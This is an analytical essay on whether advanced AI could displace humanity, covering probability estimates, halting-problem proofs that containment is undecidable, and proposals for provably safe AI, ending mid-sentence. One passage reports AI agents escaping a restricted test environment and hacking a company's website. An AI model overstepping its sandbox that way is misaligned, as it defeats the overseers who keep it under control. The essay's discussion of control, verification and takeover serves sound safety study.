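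In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what a model would have to contain to be useful for evaluating the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose, for example, that Bob argues that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stays still may be simple and precise, but it can't be used to test Bob's argument.

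A model of the argument for extinction has to meet several conditions. It must represent people and harm as things built out of smaller parts, because part of the argument is that nobody can define such concepts exactly. It must let the AI dismantle almost anything for resources, and it must allow extinction as an outcome. It must also include at least one way for the AI to get around restrictions, such as manipulating people, making copies of itself or disabling the restrictions. Finally, for a rigorous result, experts must be able to work out a strategy for the AI and prove that it is close to the best, which each of the other conditions makes harder.

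The economics-style model easily passes the last test but fails the first, because the modeller has labelled in advance which action kills everyone. Kovarik and colleagues give a model with actions labelled "help" and "harm" as an extreme example of an uninformative model. They conclude that extinction by AI might be invisible to current scientific methods whether or not the danger is real.

This weakens Cowen's argument. If researchers would probably have no good model whether or not the danger is real, the lack of one is hardly evidence that it is unreal. Nor does this support people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, because they lack a model too. Some commenters on Cowen's challenge thought that any mathematics at this stage would give a false impression of knowledge that nobody has. Others thought that researchers could model one important step, much as physicists studied atmospheric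 ignition without modelling the politics of the bomb. Kovarik and colleagues also allow for splitting the problem into parts.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the problem into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070, and gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. The AI systems it considers make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy.

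| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that do not but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
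| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last step is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be, so the figure for displacement is the 5.4% in the row above. The two lowest probabilities concern alignment and recovery. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone used a system, and thought developers would have commercial and legal reasons to avoid systems they did not trust. A trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the loss of all human power. Governments might respond to damage on that scale with recalls, laws or bans.

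In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Progress in AI alone could raise the product in the table to only 9.9%, even if it made the first two steps certain. Someone with a much higher estimate has to think that alignment or recovery is harder than Carlsmith first assumed, or that there are other routes to disaster. Fast progress could also raise the risk indirectly by leaving people less time to learn from early failures.

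Carlsmith was unsure of the numbers. Low and high guesses for every premise gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood. The calculation makes it easy to see where two people disagree, but it contains no measurement that could settle the disagreement.

### How multiplying can mislead

The arithmetic is valid if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, which people find hard to do. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems are difficult to control. If they are, three steps towards disaster each have an 80% chance, and if they are not, each has a 20% chance. Someone who considers the steps separately will give each one 50% and multiply them to get 12.5%. The correct figure is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, or 26%, because if the first step happens, the systems are probably difficult to control,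 and the other steps are then more likely.

A long list of steps can also lower the total just by being long. Many people are reluctant to say 99%, so they say 90%, and ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%. A catastrophe might also happen without one of the listed steps. For example, a laboratory could build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two for scenarios outside the list. That addition is small if the other routes are unlikely, but three independent routes at 5% each would give a total of 14%.

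Errors in the opposite direction multiply as well. Six steps at 60% come to about 5%, and six at 80% to about 26%, so a modest exaggeration at every step increases the total fivefold. Such exaggeration is easy because a reader who has just imagined powerful systems causing a trillion dollars of damage may forget how much governments and companies would have changed by then. Carlsmith worried that the whole scenario felt like one very specific way for things to go, and that most such visions of the future turn out wrong. Carlsmith also worried about having friends and colleagues who were already concerned about AI.

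Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that ordinary averages mislead when people's uncertainty about each step covers several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk is 1.6%, and we probably live in a world where it is below 3%, on this analysis. Commenters on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, objected to the use of a geometric mean, which gives very low estimates a lot of weight. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%. The geometric mean is about 0.3%, but a person who doesn't know which figure is right faces about a 5% chance of disaster. Bates could therefore be right that we probably live in a low-risk world, even if the risk that matters for a decision is much higher.

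### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of the usual ways to justify a probability works for extinction by AI. Past records do not help, because no earlier event is similar enough. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them. Physicists can then use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would make agriculture collapse. For AI, the main unknowns are future technology and how people will govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

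Without a model, predictions of catastrophe rest on judgement, and informed people's judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. Among forecasters with strong records, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave figures close to zero.

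Track records do little to show whether a forecaster's estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first would score better. A good record on elections therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster's 1% should have been one in a million. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens can also receive an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to overestimate small probabilities.

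These are good reasons not to treat 3% as a measurement, but weaker reasons to stop using numbers. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a long dispute in California among oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and others. Once they had an explicit model, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan. They could argue about particular assumptions instead of one another's conclusions, which would have been harder with words such as "significant".

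Even an agreed probability of extinction would not settle what to do. The economist Charles Jones built formal models that weigh growth from AI against the risk of extinction. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the gains can be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing levels off as people get richer, the models justify much less risk. But the models take the risk as an input, and Jones's later work on how much to spend reducing it cites expert surveys for its size. His work therefore does not supply the model that Cowen wanted.

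Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are helpful on balance even if the existential risk from AI is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to *increase* that risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

### The record to 2025, and the year after

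In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) looks for evidence of the classic route to disaster, in which AI improves itself, a step the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, then becomes superintelligent and has lethal aims. El Louadi finds that by November 2025 nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or misalignment that engineers could not reduce. People had designed every major new architecture, and performance had improved smoothly as developers used more computing power, without sudden acceleration. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on the MMLU exam fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi concludes that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely, and that fear of one distracts people from job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies.

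Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is reassuring only to the extent that one could have happened in that time. Computers in 1975 could not have redesigned themselves, so their failure to do so is almost no evidence about 2030. The exam scores are weak evidence too, because gains on any exam have to shrink as systems approach 100%, even if the systems are improving faster than before.

A better measure is the length of task AI can complete. METR, which evaluates AI systems, defines a system's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models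 now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

This undermines El Louadi's picture of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that AI is improving itself, since people could be producing the whole trend. The evidence for self-improvement is less direct. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Its authors all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, one of the two works El Louadi set out to refute, so it is not neutral. Speeding up research that people direct also falls short of the self-sustaining process Good described. Neither report therefore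 shows the sustained self-improvement that El Louadi found missing. But both cover a period after El Louadi's data, and El Louadi had conceded that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration.

The evidence about aims has changed less. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a real failure of control, but it was not lethal and does not show that such failures will resist correction. It might be one of Noema's checkpoints, but METR found that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which suggests that later checkpoints could be harder to recognise.

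### Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Anthropic's head of alignment agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%.

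Critics asked for evidence. Forlini complained that Coxon identified no dangerous project, published no emails or screenshots and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz said that vague warnings would spread fear and lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News noted that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini still thought the warning was worthwhile, partly because Coxon had given up Anthropic shares and might encourage other researchers to speak out.

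The criticism is strong against the accusation that the companies are acting irresponsibly. If managers ignored warnings, there should be documents or witnesses, and without them outsiders can't judge or correct what happened. The criticism is less effective against the prediction, because no screenshot could show that a future system will kill everyone. Coxon would need the kind of argument Cowen asked for to support that claim. The head of alignment's 10% estimate is not such an argument, although it is evidence that at least one well-placed person takes the danger seriously.

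### Ignorance favours neither side

In a 2023 essay, Cowen argued that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He thought people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future, because destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine, and concluded that society should "take the plunge".

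Alexander (2023) replies in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that total uncertainty about an outcome is no reason to expect a good one. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would conclude that it was safe just because they didn't know what it was going to do. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance would not show that the danger was small, because the items are not equally likely and a longer list would make the danger seem smaller without changing anything about the ship.

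Past cases do not provide a neutral starting point either. None of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture began has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander counters that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which suggests a risk near 100%. Both comparisons miss important differences, since earlier inventions could not make plans and earlier human species did not design their successors. Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

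Alexander's own default has the same weakness. Alexander says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But AI might destroy humanity, leave it alive without power, or leave it in charge. A person who knows nothing about the three outcomes cannot give each one 50%, because the total would be 150%. The probability therefore depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Alexander's actual estimate of 33% comes from long thought about the question, so it needs the same defence as anyone else's.

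Narayanan and Kapoor would make governments justify restricting people's freedom, and Häggström and Price would make developers justify exposing people to a risk, but neither burden of proof settles how likely displacement is.

The more confident a person is that AI is harmless or that it is dangerous, the stronger the evidence they need. Suppose someone starts with a 5% chance that AI is dangerous. Lowering that to one in a million takes evidence about 50,000 times as likely if AI is harmless as if it is dangerous. Raising it to 99% takes evidence about 1,900 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is harmless. A different starting point would change these figures, but both conclusions would still need much stronger evidence than a plausible story or the lack of a model.

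## The case that control is provably impossible

A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than either. Some computer scientists think there is already a proof that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence, for much the same reason that nobody can write a program that finds every infinite loop. Their argument starts from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem

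The halting problem is to decide, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will ever stop. A program that counts down from ten to zero will stop, but one that keeps adding one to a number, with no instruction to stop, will run forever.

Running the program does not always show whether it will ever stop, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) mentions a simple machine with only six working states that stops only after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

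Turing showed that no method works for every program. Suppose somebody had written a perfect checker, H. It takes a program and an input, and after a finite time it outputs either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H to write another program, G, which takes the text of any program p and does the following:

1. G uses H to find out whether p would stop if its input were its own text.
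2. If H outputs "stops", G goes into an endless loop.
3. If H outputs "runs forever", G stops.

Suppose G receives its own text. If H outputs "stops", G loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", G stops. H is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program. The proof of undecidability doesn't depend on how the procedure works or how fast it runs, so better hardware would not help. Neither would a brilliant AI, because an AI is also a program.

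### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice published a proof that extends Turing's result from stopping to almost everything else that programs do. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on the program's behaviour and some programs have it while others lack it. This result is known as Rice's theorem.

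The proof shows that a checker for the property could also solve the halting problem. Suppose the property is that a program prints "yes" at some point. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, a programmer writes a new program that runs T on I, with T's output hidden, and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when T stops on I. Anyone who could always tell whether a program prints "yes" could therefore always tell whether a program stops, which is impossible.

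The same method works for other properties. A program that runs forever and does nothing visible either has a given property or lacks it. The programmer picks a second program for which the opposite is true, then writes a new program that runs T first and, if T stops, behaves like the second program. Whether the new program has the property therefore depends on whether T stops.

Rice's theorem applies to safety because safety depends on what a system does. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can decide by counting.

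### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues use the same method to study whether people could contain a superintelligence. They define containment as stopping a program if it would harm humans and letting it run otherwise. This requires a procedure that decides, for any program and any input, whether running it will cause harm. Their proof that no such procedure exists has five steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I only computes something, in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone.
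2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then carries out a harmful act that takes a finite time.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If T never stops, it never reaches the harmful act. The new program is therefore harmless exactly when T runs forever.
4. Suppose that some procedure could always decide whether a program will do harm. Applied to the new program, it would reveal whether T stops.
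5. T could be any program, so this procedure would solve the halting problem. It therefore cannot exist.

This is a valid proof about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input, and that at least one of its available operations harms humans. Such a machine could run the program in step 2 with any T, so no procedure can decide in every case whether it will do harm.

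The assumption doesn't require intelligence, so an ordinary laptop connected to dangerous equipment also meets it, except that its memory is limited. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs on connected machines without proof that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war. They are confident for all practical purposes that it won't, but doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They accept that computability theory cannot settle this.

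### A program whose safety nobody knows

Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 is 3 + 5. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses the conjecture to write a short program whose safety is an open problem. The program goes through the even numbers in order, starting with 4, and looks for two primes that add up to each one. If it ever finds an even number with no such pair, it carries out a forbidden act.

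In the five steps, T is the search for a counterexample. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Anyone can fully understand its few lines, but that isn't enough to know whether it is safe.

Testing isn't enough either. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which is still the record according to *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026). Mathematicians have also proved weaker statements. *GoldbachGPU* (2026) mentions Chen's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. This theorem does not rule out a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

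Goldbach's conjecture was still open in late November 2026. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, had just released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how primes are distributed. *数学家借助AI证明黎曼猜想？* (韩, 2026) reports that another mathematician, Xu Wenqiang, thought this might bring a proof of Goldbach's conjecture closer. A checker with such a proof could approve Pérez-Acle's program, but there will always be other programs it cannot judge, whatever proofs it has.

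### Watching can confirm harm but not safety

If the Goldbach program is unsafe, running it for long enough in a sealed test will prove it, because the program will attempt the forbidden act. If it is safe, the test will never end. No record of what a program has done so far can show that it will *never* do something, because the record doesn't include what it will do next.

A proof can sometimes establish that a program will never do something, which watching it run cannot. For example, if a program's only instruction is to print "hello" over and over, its text proves that it will never print "goodbye". However, no system of machine-checkable proofs can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones.

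Suppose a formal system could prove the safety of every safe program and of no unsafe one. A checker could then run a program in isolation to see whether it attempts any harm, while searching all possible proofs for one that the program is safe. Eventually, either the test run would reveal harm or the search would find a proof. The checker would therefore always reach the right answer, which the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues rules out, so no such formal system can exist.

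No amount of safe experience could prove that AI will *never* displace humanity, though one event could refute it. Since that event would itself be the disaster, watching an AI to confirm that it does harm is useful only when the harm is smaller, or in tests where the harmful act has no real effect.

The claim that displacement is unlikely *this century* covers a limited time, which matters in principle. One can find out whether a program does harm within a million steps by running it in isolation for a million steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is right about every program can be much faster than this in the worst case. For an AI system that acts in the world, a test covering a century would also require simulating everything the system might affect.

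### Later results and what they assume

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 theorems and conjectures about what AI systems, or the people overseeing them, cannot do. They group these theorems and conjectures by the reason for the impossibility. Turing's and Rice's theorems concern the limits of deduction. Others concern the limits of learning from finite experience, causes that nobody can tell apart using the available data, conflicting goals, and problems that would take too much time or memory to solve.

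Their table also marks which results have proofs. Rice's theorem and the containment theorem both do. The entry for the uncontrollability of AI, which draws on Yampolskiy's earlier work, has a proof that is not rigorous and holds "under degenerate conditions". The table lists the claim that people cannot reliably interrupt an AI system as proven only under limited assumptions. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits of deduction rule out a 100% guarantee of security, which is much weaker than concluding that control will fail.

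*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a paper from April 2026, uses the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in ways nobody can fully predict. The same mathematics applies to a modern spreadsheet, which can express any computation given enough memory.

One objection to all these results is that real computers have limited memory. A computer with m bits of memory has only 2ᵐ possible states. If it receives no new input and is still running after 2ᵐ steps, it must have been in some state twice. Each state determines the next one, so it will repeat the same cycle forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for such a computer, because we can run it for 2ᵐ steps and see whether it has stopped.

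This is no help in practice. Faster methods work for many programs, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory will sometimes need roughly 2ᵐ steps. A phone has billions of bits, and with only 300, 2ᵐ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that a self-improving system could move to different hardware, so a lasting guarantee would have to cover every finite machine, however large. Whether a guarantee holds on all of them is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Any program that stops uses only a finite amount of memory, so asking whether a program would stop on some finite computer of any size is the same as asking whether the program stops at all.

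But a developer needs a guarantee only for the finite machines that the system could ever use. If their size has any upper limit, there are finitely many of them, and the question is decidable again. The remaining obstacle is the computation needed to check them in the worst case, which may be far more than a particular question requires. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, according to Gumbau Mezquita, which is too many for anyone to examine, but players can still prove that a particular position leads to checkmate in three moves.

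Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves. If a rule for self-modification would turn at least one safe system into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions, no procedure can decide for every system whether the next change will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of changing safely. Adding an AI supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to judge any such system would be just as hard to verify.

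Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. That goes too far, because a system can keep changing within a fixed limit. For example, a heating controller could rewrite its own schedule every night but be unable to rewrite a final step that limits the temperature to 25 degrees. Its behaviour could change forever, and it would still be easy to prove that it will never set the temperature to 30. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that this system is not general, because part of it is fixed. But then "general" means free to change in any way, and developers don't have to build systems like that. Gumbau Mezquita also says that the paper's results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

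In November 2026 Pérez-Acle proved that if a finite rulebook bases its approvals on machine-checkable evidence and approves every program that never performs a forbidden act, it must also approve some programs that do. Pérez-Acle explicitly does not claim that finite rules are impossible, that AI agents now in use fail, that harm has any particular probability, or that checking programs before they run is hopeless.

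### Does disaster follow?

These theorems do not imply that nobody can verify that a superintelligence is safe, or that a superintelligence will eventually do terrible harm.

The theorems are worst-case results. Each shows that any proposed procedure fails on at least one case, but the procedure could still succeed on every case that matters to us. The theorems also concern infinite collections of programs or inputs. For a single program with a single input, some procedure always gives the right answer. If the program is safe, for example, a procedure that always outputs "safe" is correct. People would still need to know which procedure is correct, and they may be able to find out by studying the program.

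One of the undecidable questions that Alfonseca and colleagues list is whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should. No procedure can answer this for every program. But anyone can see that a program accepts exactly one input if it compares what the user types with one stored password and accepts only an exact match. Programmers write password checkers this way so that they are easy to understand.

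A small change can also turn an open question into a settled one. Suppose the Goldbach program looked for two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, instead of two primes. All primes qualify, and so do numbers such as 8 (2 × 2 × 2). This version is provably safe. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved the corresponding conjecture in September 2026, and the proof checker Lean verified the proof, according to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026).

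The second step fails because an unverified system is not necessarily harmful. Rice's theorem also implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will benefit humanity, but this does not prove that AI cannot benefit anyone. The theorems do not give a probability of harm or benefit.

Some evidence suggests that the hard cases are uncommon. Pérez-Acle tried simple checks on 2.2 million random programs and found that a short test usually gave the right answer. The difficult programs were mostly ones that somebody had deliberately made difficult. This is only mildly reassuring, because an advanced AI system is nothing like a random program. A system that could reason about its own overseers might be more like the programs made to be difficult.

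Pessimists have a stronger argument if they combine the theorems with how AI models are made. A programmer can choose to write a password checker that is easy to verify. Developers of today's AI models choose an architecture and a training method, but training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Nothing in this process favours models whose safety is easy to prove. Developers who look for a proof after training have no general method that is certain to find one, even if the model is safe. This argument counts only against relying on verification after training, and developers could work differently.

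### Machines that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build alignment into a system's architecture instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. They would start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and none needs a universal checker because its construction proves that it has the property.

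They would also require every system to stop after a limited number of steps. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains how this would work for neural networks. A standard network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. A developer could in principle check its output for every possible input. An AI agent that runs the network in a loop may never finish, so the developer adds a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

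Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of about 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take two weeks on a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second. They also want few enough final states, perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one.

If an AI system is guaranteed to halt, its alignment is decidable in principle, but checking every case could take an impossible amount of computation. A 40-character message, at eight bits per character, has about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible versions, too many to test. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a separate program, the judge, that examines each output before it takes effect and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The complete system's outputs then always meet the judge's criteria, whatever the network does.

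The proposal's weakness is that a program that stops can still do harm. A program could send one command to open a dam's floodgates and finish within a second, and the water would still flood the valley. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed stopping does not guarantee alignment and only makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned. They also say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Somebody would have to describe acceptable behaviour exactly, including the effects of an output as well as the output itself. This difficulty would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

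Gumbau Mezquita objects that the proposal establishes the safety of one fixed system but not of whatever a self-improving system might become. Melo and colleagues could reply that each new version must also consist of proven components. The guarantee would then last as long as that rule did, but the rule would have to hold through every change to the system, and someone would have to enforce it on every developer.

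### What a cautious checker could do

The theorems rule out a universal safety checker, meaning a procedure that approves every safe program, rejects every harmful one and always reaches an answer. They still allow a checker that sometimes refuses to approve a safe program. A checker that refuses every program is safe but useless. A better one would approve a program only if it came with a valid proof of safety. It would refuse the Goldbach program today and approve it if somebody proved the conjecture.

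Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment requires people to let every harmless program run, so it excludes cautious checkers that block some of them. That is a reasonable definition of perfect containment, but people who want to avoid displacement can reject many safe systems as long as they approve no dangerous ones. Pérez-Acle similarly argues that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse.

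Engineers already accept this trade in formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to prove that a program meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers use it for safety-critical tasks such as train scheduling, but argue that it works only for restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics, poverty or climate change, they argue, would need to run any program and take in the state of the world. They offer no proof of this prediction about which systems will be useful. A system might help with an epidemic by proposing a vaccine within a fixed time limit, and people could then test the vaccine before using it.

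Engineers, including those who hope to build provably safe systems, therefore don't yet know whether verifiable systems can be capable enough. Computability theory also doesn't settle whether developers would limit themselves to such systems if less restricted ones were more profitable. Some other arguments that control is impossible, such as substrate-needs convergence, depend on competition and selection among machines, so we can't use the halting problem to judge whether they are right.

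## The case that safety can be designed in and proved

Some researchers accept that developers should have to show that powerful AI is safe, and think developers can do it. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is safe, so these researchers want developers to design systems from the start to be verifiable.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI should be made safe the way bridges were. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

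### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions change its surroundings. The specification states exactly which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right, and produces a proof or a numerical bound that other people can check.

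One proposed example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification would require it to reject any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen. The world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease. The verifier would approve a sequence only if its risk, according to that model, was below a cautious limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked, not by how feasible it is.

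| Part | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models that provably agree with the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None, or the intuitions of human judges | Exact rules for limited properties, or rules that AI writes and people audit | Exact rules for broad safety, or for everything people might want |
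| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or ordinary tests | Automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every case if they ran forever | A known limit on what remains unchecked, a proven bound on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier of grade 8 or higher. The other two parts must also be good, because we can learn little about the world from a flawless proof about a poor world model.

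Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. Economies and ecosystems are too complex for that, so machine learning would have to produce much of the model, along with an estimate of its uncertainty. Human behaviour is even harder to model. The model could list everything a person might plausibly do, and the verifier would check the system against every item. That avoids predicting what people will do, but a longer list makes it harder for any useful system to pass the check.

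Errors in the world model add up over the steps of a plan, so a guarantee weakens the further ahead it reaches. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and watching for signs that the model is wrong. If such signs appear, a simpler backup would take over, because just switching off a controller can be unsafe, as it would be in a moving car.

Critics object that the world may be too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system could carry out a complicated plan against humanity only if accurate prediction were possible, so if a system is dangerous enough that people need a world model to guard against it, such a model must be possible. This reply is only partly convincing, because a harmful plan requires predicting only what matters to that plan, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every harmful side effect. The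 system's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't audit. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing them down in a world model at least lets others challenge them.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. One program that checks proofs in all of mainstream mathematics is only 300 lines long. An untrustworthy AI could therefore write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. People would have to trust only the checker, which AI would not be allowed to write.

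People would write the specification, with help from AI. AI would discover the method, write the code and prove it correct. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the finished programs would not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Other software would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy case in which a network learned to add numbers. Researchers converted its method into Python code and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data.

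Hardware would enforce the scheme. Chips would run a program only if it came with a valid proof, and DNA machines and drones would also need one to act. A terrorist who wanted to release an engineered virus would then face separate barriers to designing, manufacturing and delivering it. If someone tampered with a device, it would erase the secret keys it needs to operate.

Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AI. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They argue that because computers have a finite number of states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and a powerful AI may find it.

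But the theorem concerns whether a proof exists, and people may fail to find one even when it does. A system can be safe even if its shortest safety proof is too long for anyone to write down. The axioms may also describe the world incompletely. The lack of a proof might then mean only that the property fails in an imaginary world that fits the axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without an explicit proof, but say that people would then depend on evidence that an adversary could manipulate. That is a good reason to prefer proofs where they are available, but it does not establish that every other approach will fail.

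### A bound on the probability of harm

Proofs about code rely on a description of the world chosen in advance. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines what people can guarantee when they don't know which description is right.

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule the only member who sees the danger. A committee that always follows its most pessimistic member never underestimates the danger, but it may never do anything. The researchers look for a rule in between, which follows the most pessimistic member who is still credible.

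Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ), and data then make it more or less probable according to Bayes' rule:

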